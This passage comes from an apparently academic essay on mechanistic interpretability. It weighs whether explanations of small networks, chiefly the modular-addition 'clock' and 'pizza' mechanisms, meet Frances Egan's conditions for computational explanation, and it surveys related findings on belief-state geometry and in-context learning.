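The proof over three numbers is some four million times shorter than running every sequence, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The proofs in the last two rows differ in how they bound a sum of two terms that share a number. Taking the worst case of each term separately lets the shared number have two different values at once, which is too pessimistic. One of the terms barely changes with the number it doesn't share, so Gross and colleagues added that term's average to the other term and took a separate worst case only for the small variation left over. This step depends on a fact about the mechanism, and it doubled the accuracy they could prove.

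The network's true accuracy can be higher than the bound of 70.2 per cent, because the proof has to allow for the most harmful values the unexplained parts could take. Ordinary ablation replaces those parts with typical values instead. The gap between the bound and the true accuracy is therefore a rough measure of what the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found some direct support for this. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the single pattern in the explanation.

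The worst case can also be far worse than what actually happens. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that produce the attention scores, the individual errors were small, but the worst possible combination of them was orders of magnitude larger than the real combined error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity together, but researchers would have to solve this problem before the method could grade explanations of large models.

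### Adding up rectangles

Feed-forward layers are harder to handle in this way, because the ReLU responds differently on either side of zero. Zhong and colleagues had shown that the feed-forward layer in a pizza network doubles an angle, but not how it does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explained how, using 151 transformers with constant attention trained to add modulo 59.

The hidden units fall into groups, one for each key frequency. Within a group, each unit's input is a wave with its own shift, φ. The weights connecting the unit to the possible answers form another wave, whose shift is almost exactly 2φ. The shifts are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

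Adding up the units in a group is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each unit supplies one rectangle, with a height given by the two waves at its shift and a width given by the size of its weights. The exact area, for shifts from −π to π, is

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is two thirds of the clock's score for answer c. The ReLU makes this possible because it flattens the lower half of its input wave, and the flattened wave contains a part that oscillates twice as fast. Multiplying by a wave with the doubled shift and adding up the products keeps only that part, as the Fourier transform picks one wave out of a list. In a pizza network, the whole sum is also multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is the same for every unit in the group.

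Even a few rectangles give a sum close to the exact area. With modulus 7, frequency 1 and five units at evenly spaced shifts, the sum for 5 + 4 is 0.71 for the right answer, 2, and 0.45 for the answer 3, while the exact areas are 0.67 and 0.42. These figures leave out the distance factor. In the main trained network, which had 512 hidden units, the error was 3 to 5 per cent of the average size of the integral, depending on the frequency.

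The researchers also bounded this error for all inputs at once, at 48 to 70 per cent, using a calculation whose length grows only in proportion to the number of weights. A bound below 100 per cent is informative, but these are more than ten times the real errors. The researchers attributed the difference to an incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' gaps and overlaps cancel.

In 100 of the 151 networks, every hidden unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. These networks had 358 combinations of network and frequency, and the measured errors were below 10 per cent in 295 of them. The account therefore covers most networks of this design. It doesn't apply unchanged to Nanda and colleagues' network, where attention does some of the multiplication.

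Unlike a fitted formula alone, the integral explains why units with these weights produce the clock's wave. It also implies that the error should shrink if a network has more units or more evenly spaced shifts.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one mechanism can pass the same test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine its value, and one can ask whether an explanation is identifiable in the same sense. For example, a network could compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, in two ways at once. Two hidden units detect "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and the output adds them. Two other units detect "at least one" and "both", and the output subtracts the second from the first. The output then adds the two results and counts any total above one half as a 1, so either pair of units would be enough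 on its own.

If a researcher deletes either pair of units, the remaining pair still gets all four inputs right. Two researchers could therefore report different algorithms with equally good evidence. Swapping activity between inputs would show that neither account is complete. If one pair receives its activity from an input whose answer is 0 while the other pair keeps its activity from an input whose answer is 1, the total stays above one half, so the network still answers 1.

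Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that swapping doesn't always settle the matter either. They trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three units each so that it was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and the units in each could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then tried two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where every swap had the predicted effect, with at least one for each algorithm.

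The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues looked for sub-networks first, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. When they started from algorithms, it rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one place where an algorithm fitted.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement, since adding one harmless connection to a working sub-network produces another that is counted separately. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A network with 113 possible answers has a harder task than XOR, so there is some reason to expect fewer competing explanations, but nobody could check this by listing every sub-network. Larger networks can still have many working sub-networks. One trained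 to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 in its last few layers alone.

Whether this matters depends on what explanations are for. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by its usefulness, just as biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without choosing one level as the real one.

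This argument is persuasive for explanations at different levels of detail, but less so for the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, which explain the same behaviour at the same level and disagree about which logic gates the network uses. At most one of them can be right about a particular unit, unless the unit's role is a matter of convention.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view, that each network's internal steps contain a single explanation of its behaviour. They distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's activity at each layer. Requiring a match at every layer would exclude many of the rival explanations found by Méloux and colleagues, since an algorithm that describes only a few units doesn't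 account for the rest. Méloux and colleagues make a similar suggestion, noting that current interchange tests don't require an explanation to cover every part of the network or to justify leaving parts out.

Researchers may also be able to tell whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers an algorithm for estimating this.

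### How flexible may the translation be?

In the matching task, researchers only had to rotate the network's activity to find the algorithm. The test becomes worthless if they allow complicated enough translations between activity and algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activity in each layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it.

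A sufficiently flexible translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's steps can carry out the algorithm itself, so the network needs no part that corresponds to those steps. If every input leaves a distinct trace in a layer, the translation can identify the input from the trace, look up what the algorithm would do after a swap, and supply whatever activity produces that answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice with language models of 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to". The proposed algorithm finds the repeated name and gives the other one. With a flexible translation trained for the purpose, they got perfect accuracy on the swaps in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

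This is a modern version of Putnam and Searle's argument about physical systems. Geiger and colleagues say that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of translations. They don't give a general rule for which classes are suitable, and they think it should depend on what we want from explanations, especially prediction and generalization. Researchers usually allow only rotations and similar linear maps, but that isn't always right. Some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store its symbols in a form that no linear map can separate.

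Sutter and colleagues' own experiments support requiring the translation to generalize. When they trained it on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. It had apparently learned about particular names, but a claim about how the network identifies the recipient should hold for any name. Linear maps also followed the network's progress in training more closely than flexible ones did, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this into a principled argument for preferring linear maps.

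The modular addition result is less exposed to this problem than many others. Nanda and colleagues used the network's output weights to find the ten directions that hold the sines and cosines of the sum. They did not train a translation to make the network match the clock algorithm, so no separate function could have done the adding.

### What the unexplained remainder means

The formula for the logits left 5 per cent of their variance unexplained. Because variance is an average of squares, the typical error was about 22 per cent as large as the typical variation in the logits. The 5 per cent figure also doesn't show how the error is spread across inputs. If all of it fell on 1 per cent of the input pairs, the formula would be useless for those pairs.

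The replacement test shows that the five-wave formula gives the right answer for every pair, even though it misses part of the logits. A wrong answer for even one pair would add at least 0.00005 to the average loss, about a thousand times the loss that Nanda and colleagues measured after the replacement.

The small share of variance that a formula leaves unexplained can still reflect part of the mechanism, as it did in the networks described in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. These networks were supposed to use the pizza algorithm, but the pizza formula explained only 86 per cent of the variance in their logits, while the clock formula explained 98 per cent. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that they used the clock algorithm and dismissed the other 2 per cent as noise.

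The researchers split the ReLU into two parts, using ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The part with the absolute value matched the pizza formula at 99 per cent and the clock formula at only 85 per cent. The rest of the difference came from a weak second wave in the input to most hidden units, at twice the unit's main frequency. This wave contributes most to the right answer when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, where the pizza formula's score is weakest. The networks used the pizza formula, with a correction from the second wave that made their logits look like the clock formula's.

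Saying that a network computes a function imperfectly also raises a philosophical problem. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input, where it gives the wrong answer. A more complicated algorithm that includes the exception would describe the network perfectly. By a strict definition, the network implements the complicated algorithm, and its wrong answer is no longer a mistake. They suggest two reasons to prefer the simple algorithm anyway. It may lead to better predictions, and the larger system around the network may treat the wrong answer as an error to correct. Training does this by adjusting the weights whenever the network's answers on the training set are wrong or uncertain.

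Nanda and colleagues' network computes addition modulo 113 exactly, but it only approximates the sum of five waves that is supposed to produce those answers. The trigonometric identities also describe the steps in between only approximately. Whether the network also uses another method that resembles a clock depends on the 5 per cent that the waves leave unexplained. If that part varies with a − b, as the scores of a pizza network do, then some of the network works as a pizza. If it has no pattern, "approximately a clock" is the best description.

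## Does the modular addition finding meet Egan's standard?

Egan takes her examples from theories of the brain, and the two chapters the five conditions are based on appeared years before Nanda and colleagues analyzed their network. Applying the conditions to the network therefore goes beyond her work, and the conclusions are not hers. Whether the network meets the conditions depends on which function one means when saying that it computes a known function.

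### The sums and the waves

One possibility is addition modulo 113, the function that supplied the right answers in training. The other is the set of functions that the network's parts compute on the way to an answer. These are the sines and cosines of a and b, the products of those sines and cosines, and the waves in a + b − c that add up to the scores. "The waves" will refer to all of these functions, since each is a wave or a combination of waves.

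At first sight, the waves are the wrong kind of thing to meet Egan's standard. She treats a function as a mapping from arguments to values, and she counts the algorithm that computes the mapping as a further part of the theory. The trigonometric identities look like an algorithm for modular addition. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, place mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level, the middle of Marr's three levels, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi put their test of a faithful explanation at the same level. On this view, the function is just modular addition, and the waves are part of how the network computes it.

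One could say the same about Egan's own examples, however. If someone defined edge detection as a mathematical function from images to outlines, Marr's Laplacian would become a step in an algorithm for computing that function, although nothing about the visual system would have changed. The waves look like an algorithm only because the capacity they serve, adding modulo 113, already has a mathematical definition. They still fit Egan's general form, in which a system achieves a capacity by computing some mathematical function. She also writes that theorists specify a function "typically in terms of an algorithm for computing the function", so she does not expect a neat separation between function and algorithm.

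The waves can also be seen as a function if we consider the network's full output. For each pair of inputs, it produces 113 scores, and its answer is the position of the highest one. The mapping from pairs to lists of scores is also a function, and a sum of five waves approximates it. On this view, clock and pizza networks compute different functions, because a pizza network's score for the right answer depends on the difference between the two inputs and a clock network's does not.

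Egan says that theorists would change their proposed algorithm if they learned that the device computes a different function from the one the algorithm specifies. Zhong and colleagues made a change like this when they replaced the clock formula with the pizza formula for some of their networks. The two formulas give the same answers but different scores, so they specify different functions if the scores count as the output. There is good reason to count them, since the training program calculates the loss from all 113 scores. Two networks could still reach the same scores by different steps, and then only the algorithm would distinguish them.

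| Condition | Addition modulo 113 | The waves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People understand the function independently | Met, trivially | Met |
| 2. A rule specifies it and predicts new outputs | Met, for answers only | Met, for answers and scores |
| 3. The system computes it | Met exactly, but a lookup table would meet it too | Met approximately |
| 4. An ecological component links it to the capacity | Nothing left to link | Met only in a thin form |
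| 5. It supports talk of mistakes | Met | Met, and it helps to locate the cause |

### Known in advance, and able to predict

Addition modulo 113 meets condition 1 because anyone who can read a clock understands this kind of addition. For Egan, a familiar function is valuable because it makes sense of input-output pairs that might otherwise look like a jumble. The researchers who trained the network knew the function before they had the pairs, so the pairs never looked like a jumble to them.

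The mechanism inside the network was unfamiliar at first. Each of the 113 numbers had a vector of 128 coordinates, and nothing in the raw values suggested a method of adding. After a Fourier transform reduced these vectors to a few waves, the researchers could use school trigonometry to work out which products to look for in the later layers. This is the benefit Egan describes in her integrator example.

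For addition, the rule required by condition 2 is to add the two numbers and take the remainder. The rule gives an answer for every pair, but whether the network gives the same answer depends on the stage of training. While the network was still memorizing the training pairs, a researcher who saw only those pairs might reasonably have proposed addition, but the rule would have failed on most of the others. After training, the rule is correct for every pair, though it predicts only which of the 113 scores is highest.

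The waves predict much more. A formula with five frequencies and five weights reproduces most of the variation in all the scores. It also covers situations that never arise in ordinary use, predicting that removing one of the five frequencies will do damage and that removing any of the other 51 will not. However, Fuentes and colleagues' test shows that the identities predict the network's behaviour only for whole numbers.

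### Does the network compute these functions?

Saying that Egan's pocket calculator computes addition requires some idealization, because addition covers infinitely many numbers and the calculator can show only so many digits. The modular addition network needs no idealization, because its task has 12,769 cases and it gets all of them right.

But a machine that stored all the answers would also meet the condition. Egan discusses an argument by another philosopher, Lawrence Shapiro, that shows why this matters. Shapiro argued in 2000 that when very different things have the same high-level property, either they are alike in the ways that matter or the generalizations that cover them are "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps catch mice. Egan gives him much the same reply as she gives Klein, that things that add agree over an enormous range of inputs. This reply works less well for modular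 addition, because a few dozen printed pages could list every input with its answer, and the description "computes addition modulo 113" would cover those pages as well as the clock network.

The waves do separate the two, although the trained network also contains a small table. Millière and Buckner write that the embedding essentially memorizes which rotation goes with each number. The network therefore looks up cos(wa), as one would in a printed table of cosines, instead of calculating it. But this table has only 113 rows, one for each number, while a table of every pair would have 12,769. The network has to compute the rest. It produces cos(w(a + b)) even for pairs that were not in its training data, which a stored list of the training pairs could not do.

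The weights and ablations show that the network's answers depend on these waves. This satisfies Egan's requirement of a causal organization that matches the function, because she allows the match to be approximate.

The network is an easier case than the brain in one respect, because engineers have already arranged for a chip's physical states to stand for particular activation values. A neuroscientist has to decide which number a pattern of firing stands for, while a researcher studying the network only has to notice that the activation values lie on a cosine. Rabiza assumes something similar in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a paper on explainable AI that treats artificial neurons as mathematical abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware. The worry that almost anything can be mapped to almost any function is therefore smaller here, at least for the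 cosine waves.

### What is the network's normal environment?

Condition 4 is the hardest to apply. One of Egan's examples, from Randy Gallistel's work, is the Tunisian desert ant, which finds its way back to the nest from any point on its search for food. The explanation is that the ant computes the displacement vector from its position to the nest. This gets the ant home only because the nest stays in place, since if someone moved it, the ant could compute the vector correctly and still miss.

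For addition modulo 113, there is no comparable gap between computing the function and succeeding at the task. In Egan's general form, the explanation would be that the network adds modulo 113 by computing addition modulo 113, so no fact about the network's surroundings could make it more informative.

Mathematics explains nearly all of how the network gets from waves to the right answer. The trigonometric identities and the shape of the cosine explain why the right answer scores highest, and they hold in any environment. Marr's theory, by contrast, needs a fact about the world to get from a change of sign in a smoothed image to an edge.

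Some facts about the network's surroundings do matter. The experimenters filled in the whole addition table with one rule, then picked 30 per cent of the entries for training. If they had used a different rule for the other 70 per cent, the same internal calculation would have given wrong answers there. The table's uniformity plays a role like that of the rigidity of objects in Ullman's theory. It explains why a method that works on the training pairs also works on the rest, but not why the waves give sums.

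The labelling is also relevant. Someone outside the network decided which symbol is 55 and which is 71. If people numbered the same symbols from 1 to 113 instead of 0 to 112, the unchanged network would give answers that are off by 1.

It is also unclear whose capacity this is. Egan says that the capacities cognitive science explains, such as seeing or reaching for things, belong to the whole organism. The mechanisms inside us compute integrals, and it would be a kind of category mistake to say that we do. The modular addition network does nothing else that adding modulo 113 could help with. One could say that the capacity belongs to the people who use its answers, as with a pocket calculator. This would suit a network that added hours modulo 12, because people number hours in a cycle of twelve, and an ecological component should include conventions of this kind. No comparable convention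 uses 113, which the experimenters chose. The waves therefore meet condition 4 only in a weak sense, because they link a function to a success that the experimenters defined.

### Right and wrong answers

Addition gives a clear standard of correctness. The fully trained network makes no mistakes, so this standard is useful only for judging partly trained or damaged networks.

The waves can help explain mistakes as well as identify them, just as a miscalculated vector explains why the drunk person in Egan's example misses the cup. If damage left a network with only the wave of frequency 14, the wrong answers it scored highest would be the numbers 8 away from the right one, because those are its neighbours on that wave's circle. A damaged pizza network would instead fail for particular differences between a and b. There would be no reason to expect either pattern in errors from a badly memorized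 table.

Under the wave account, states inside the network can also be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, like Millière and Buckner, use Jacqueline Harding's criteria for when a pattern of activity represents something. The activity must carry information about the thing, the network must use that information, and the activity must be capable of misrepresenting the thing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain the last criterion as a swap. If one inserts activity from another input, the network should treat the present input as though it had the other input's property. The wave account predicts the result of such a swap. When the network adds 55 and 71, the activity in the ten directions encodes 13. If one replaces it with the activity from a pair that sums to 20, the scores should peak at 20, and the activity would have misrepresented the sum of 55 and 71.

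Training sets the standard of correctness for addition, but no one trained the network to produce a sum of five cosines, so the standard for the waves comes from the researcher's description. The 5 per cent of the scores' variance outside the formula counts as a miscalculation only if one accepts the formula as what the network computes. Egan would not object, since in her view mistakes always depend on an interpretation.

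### Which number does each symbol stand for?

Suppose an observer can see everything that happens inside the network but doesn't know which symbol stands for which number. How much of that labelling could the observer work out? The argument below starts from Egan's description of an adder, but she doesn't make it herself.

Take a network that adds modulo 7 and call its seven symbols A to G. The observer records that B and B give C, that D and G give C, that F and E give C, and so on for every pair. Here are two ways to assign numbers to the symbols:

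| Symbol | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Doubled reading | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The doubled reading multiplies each number in the usual reading by 2 and takes the remainder after dividing by 7. When F and E give C, the usual reading is 5 + 4 = 2 and the doubled reading is 3 + 1 = 4, which is also correct. Every other sum is correct too, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).

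The same trick works modulo 113 with any multiplier u from 1 to 112. Since 113 is prime, multiplying by u gives every symbol a different number. Each of these 112 readings makes the network a perfect adder, and there are no others. The symbol that leaves every other symbol unchanged when added must be 0, and once the observer chooses a number u for one other symbol, adding that symbol to itself repeatedly determines the numbers of all the rest. A 12-hour clock has only four such readings, with multipliers 1, 5, 7 and 11, because the other multipliers send different hours to the same number.

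Arithmetic that doesn't wrap around gives less freedom in interpreting the states. One could read a calculator's 53 + 47 = 100 as 106 + 94 = 200, but then no state would stand for an odd number. Doubling the numbers on a circle only changes their order, so every number still has a state.

Some apparent facts about the network depend on the reading. In the usual reading, F + E passes 7 and wraps around, but in the doubled reading it is 3 + 1, which does not wrap. The observer cannot tell from the network's internals which sums wrap or which numbers are neighbours. The key frequencies also change with the reading. Doubling every number in Nanda and colleagues' network changes its frequencies from 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 to 7, 39, 36, 21 and 26. Multiplying by 14 instead would change frequency 14 to frequency 1.

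Relabelling the symbols changes both their numbers and the frequency, but the changes cancel, so the network still places each symbol at the same angle. The waves are therefore more firmly determined than the numbers. This may also explain why networks with different starting weights end up with different key frequencies. Each symbol starts with a random vector, and relabelling can turn any frequency into any other, so nothing in the set-up favours one frequency.

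The figure of 112 is correct only if an input symbol and the answer with the same label must stand for the same number. Inside the network the two are separate, and only people's numbering connects them. Without that connection, the observer could also add any constant s to every input and 2s to every answer, giving 112 × 113 = 12,656 readings.

Other relabellings change the function itself, as in Shagrir's example of a gate that computes either AND or OR. If one adds 1 to every number, inputs and answers alike, the network computes a + b − 1. That function is less familiar than addition, so condition 1 might count against it. But familiarity does not always rule out the alternative function. Nguyen's work on discrete logarithms implies that a network that adds modulo 112 also multiplies the nonzero numbers modulo 113 if one labels its symbols differently, and people understand multiplication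 well.

Egan says that a complete computational explanation specifies the mapping from states to numbers. The people who built this network's training table specified that mapping. Their labels let someone enter 55 and 71 and read the output as 13, the remainder when 126 is divided by 113. The labels don't add to the observer's predictions about what happens inside the network. They also don't affect which answers are mistakes, because an answer that is wrong in one of the 112 readings is wrong in all of them. The labels seem to belong under condition 4, as a fact about how the network is used in its surroundings.

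Egan can accept most of this. She can still say that the network computes addition modulo 113, since that is true under all 112 readings. The case also fits her more recent view that there is little point in asking whether a state really represents a particular vector. The stronger wording of her 2018 talk, in which a system's states literally represent arguments and values, is harder to keep, because one cannot say which argument a state of this network represents without consulting the builders' labels.

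The choice of reading is open because the network performs only one operation, and a network that did more with its symbols would leave less choice. Suppose the network modulo 7 could also multiply. In the usual reading, F times E is 5 × 4, which leaves 6, so the network would answer G. In the doubled reading, F times E is 3 × 1 = 3, but G stands for 5, so the doubled reading fails. In general, (ua)(ub) equals u(ab) for every pair only if u is 1. Adding multiplication would therefore fix all 113 numbers without information from outside the network, including the connection between inputs and answers.

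### How philosophers have read the case

Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to treating the case as a model of good explanation. They cite Nanda and colleagues' account as an explanation that matches a network's activity step by step, unlike others that noticeably change a network's performance when researchers substitute them for part of the network. To justify believing such an account, they adapt Putnam's argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. They argue that it would likewise be an extraordinary coincidence if an explanation predicted what happens at each layer of a network but had nothing to do with how the network works.

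The strength of this argument depends on how many wrong explanations would predict equally well. If an explanation predicts only the scores, its success is not so extraordinary a coincidence, since the clock formula can closely fit the scores of a network that largely uses the pizza method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi protect the argument from this problem by requiring the explanation to fit every layer. Nanda and colleagues' checks on the heads, hidden units and output weights go a long way towards meeting that requirement.

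For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, though, the account is good because it is causal and mechanistic. They distinguish such explanations from appeals to a general law (a rod expands because all metals expand when heated) and from appeals to a purpose (the heart exists to pump blood). "It answers 13 because 55 + 71 is 13 modulo 113" looks more like an appeal to purpose than an account of causes. This supports the distinction between the sums and the waves, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not draw it themselves.

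One could even call the case an ordinary mechanistic explanation whose parts happen to do something mathematical. *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* does not discuss modular addition, but it describes a method that fits it. Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study trained networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a capacity into smaller functions, finding the parts responsible for each, and then rebuilding the system from what they have learned. Their example is a set of curve detectors, involving about 50,000 weights, in an image classifier called InceptionV1. After working out how the detectors function, one of the researchers who studied them set the weights of a new version by hand, and it responded to images in much the same way.

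Nanda and colleagues' work has a similar structure. They divided the task into looking up angles, combining them and scoring answers, and assigned these steps to the embedding, the middle layers and the output weights. They also partly rebuilt the network by replacing the hidden units' activity with formulas. The variables in the formulas correspond to identifiable parts and directions, so the account would probably also satisfy Kaplan's requirement, at least in the version that requires only some variables to match components. A mechanist could therefore accept the whole account and still deny that the mathematics gives it a special status. Curve detectors have no comparable mathematical identity underlying them, yet Kästner and Crook find the account of them just as explanatory.

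Without the mathematics, a researcher would still have every weight and activation. For any one sum, they could produce what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the straightforward explanation, a complete trace of the calculation, which amounts to a proof that this input gives this output. But all 12,769 such proofs would not explain why the right answer comes out every time. The trigonometric identity explains that in one line. The identity alone doesn't show that this network uses it, though, since a pizza network gets the same sums right by a different method. Mechanistic evidence is needed to tell which method a network uses.

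*Evaluating Explanations* borrows from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that small changes make it fit worse or make it more complicated. A description of the network as a table is easy to vary, because one can change a single entry and leave the others as they were. The identity is hard to vary, because changing the minus sign in cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) to a plus gives cos(w(a − b)), which would mean the network subtracts. The weights that Nanda and colleagues measured for the two products have opposite signs, which rules that change out. The five fitted weights α are much easier to vary, which fits their smaller role in the explanation.

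The most sceptical reading is that the finding explains only a toy model. Millière and Buckner take a middle position. They present the network as evidence against the view that language models are giant lookup tables, because although its early training looks like memorization, the later phases show that transformers can learn general, rule-like algorithms. They also warn that the small models in this kind of research may differ from large language models in design, objective, data and size.

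Millière and Buckner's argument refutes the claim that transformers can only memorize, since one counterexample is enough. It gives little reason to think that a language model follows a rule in any particular case. They say that language models might undergo similar transitions for more complicated abilities, but only if the training text contains enough information and the pressure to predict it is strong enough. In the modular addition experiment, networks that saw too few of the pairs did not generalize, even though they had only one table to learn. The pressure seems to have come mainly from weight decay, not from prediction.

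## Which other known functions have been recognized in small networks?

Researchers have recognized group multiplication, a function from pure mathematics and the nearest relative of modular addition, in small networks, along with functions from statistics and computer science. They have also found the rotation method in a network that draws its answers instead of scoring the possible answers.

### Modular addition in pictures

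A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a one-layer diffusion transformer to add modulo 23, with handwritten letters from A to W standing for the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of F (5) and V (21), it should draw D (3), because 5 + 21 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. The model grokked when trained on 90 per cent of the pairs.

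When each number was always shown as the same picture, the attention layer's activity consisted mostly of waves at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. At the input to the feed-forward layer, these single waves had largely been replaced by products of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. Attention produces these products, and it also produces some of the products in Nanda and colleagues' network.

The model has no logits, so the researchers could not read the directions for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) from the output weights. Instead, they estimated the directions from the model's activity when they placed the correct picture in the answer's position. The trigonometric identities explained 87 to 96 per cent of the variance in activity along these directions. At frequency 1, for example, the two products in the cosine identity had weights of 138,910 and −139,849, nearly equal and opposite, as in the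 identity. These results are somewhat weaker evidence than Nanda and colleagues had, because the researchers used the right answers to choose the directions.

With 256 different pictures per number, the one-layer model did not generalize until the researchers added a feed-forward layer before the attention layer. This layer grouped the pictures by letter, and the model then reached 94 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs. To find out when the model did the arithmetic, Kim and colleagues put a wrong letter, partly covered in noise, into the answer's position at different points in the 50 drawing steps. The model could replace the letter with the right one early on, but from step 20 it never did. It seems to compute the sum first and use the remaining steps to draw the answer.

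### Keeping track of a hidden state

A hidden Markov process produces a sequence of symbols by moving between states that an observer cannot see. One simple process repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 chosen at random. An observer who starts at an unknown point in this cycle has to work out from the symbols which of the three steps comes next.

Bayes' rule gives the best way to do this. For each state, one multiplies its current probability by the chance that it would produce the symbol just observed, moves that amount to the state that follows, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In matrix form, with η for the current probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ for the table of chances of producing symbol x and moving to each state, the new probabilities are

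η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. These probabilities are called the belief state. The table shows some belief states for the three-symbol cycle.

| Symbols so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random symbol is next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
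| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After either "1, 0" or "0, 1", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the symbol after that must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A network trained only to predict the next symbol therefore predicts later symbols more accurately if it distinguishes the two cases.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used this theory to predict what they would find inside transformers. Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief state is then three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer on Mess3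 sequences and found a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final running vector to the three probabilities. The map reproduced the fractal.

A linear map with 64 inputs can fit patterns that aren't there, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

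Mess3 is a fairly easy test because each of its belief states gives different odds for the next symbol. A network that predicts those odds well already has almost everything it needs to reconstruct the belief state. A second process, made of two random bits followed by their XOR, is a harder test because many of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next symbol. If the transformer kept only what it needed to predict the next symbol, it would merge these states.

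The transformer represented belief states separately even when they gave the same odds for the next symbol. The distances between belief states explained 95 per cent of the variance in the distances between the transformer's representations of them, while the odds for the next symbol explained only 31 per cent. The whole pattern appeared only in the combined activity of all the layers, which makes sense because the last layer needs only the next prediction.

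These results show that the transformers represent the output of Bayes' rule, but not how they get from one belief state to the next, which Shai and colleagues say they did not test. Someone has also built a transformer by hand that predicts the XOR process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so there is more than one way to solve the task. The finding is therefore less complete than the one for modular addition. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), which extends the Mess3 experiment to study scale, cautiously describes the representations as "Bayes-like".

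To test the updating itself, researchers have to make it hard for a network to memorize one process. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a test in which every sequence comes from a new process with five hidden states and five symbols, and begins with a description of that process. After every symbol, the network has to give the probability of each hidden state, which the researchers can compare with the exact answer. Training sequences have 20 steps, so testing on longer ones shows whether the network learned a rule it can keep applying.

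Other work extends the theory to more complicated sources. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies it to several agents that exchange information. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applies it to language models whose input comes from a process absent from their training data.

### Fitting a line to examples

A network can also learn a pattern from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the number 3. If the rule is y = wx, then w is 2 and the answer is 6.

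Two standard ways to find w are least squares and gradient descent. Least squares gives the best value directly, by dividing the sum of xy by the sum of x², which here is 10/5 = 2. Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly changes w in the direction that reduces the error. Starting from zero with a step size (learning rate) of 0.2, w becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the predictions for x = 3 are 3, 4.5 and 5.25.

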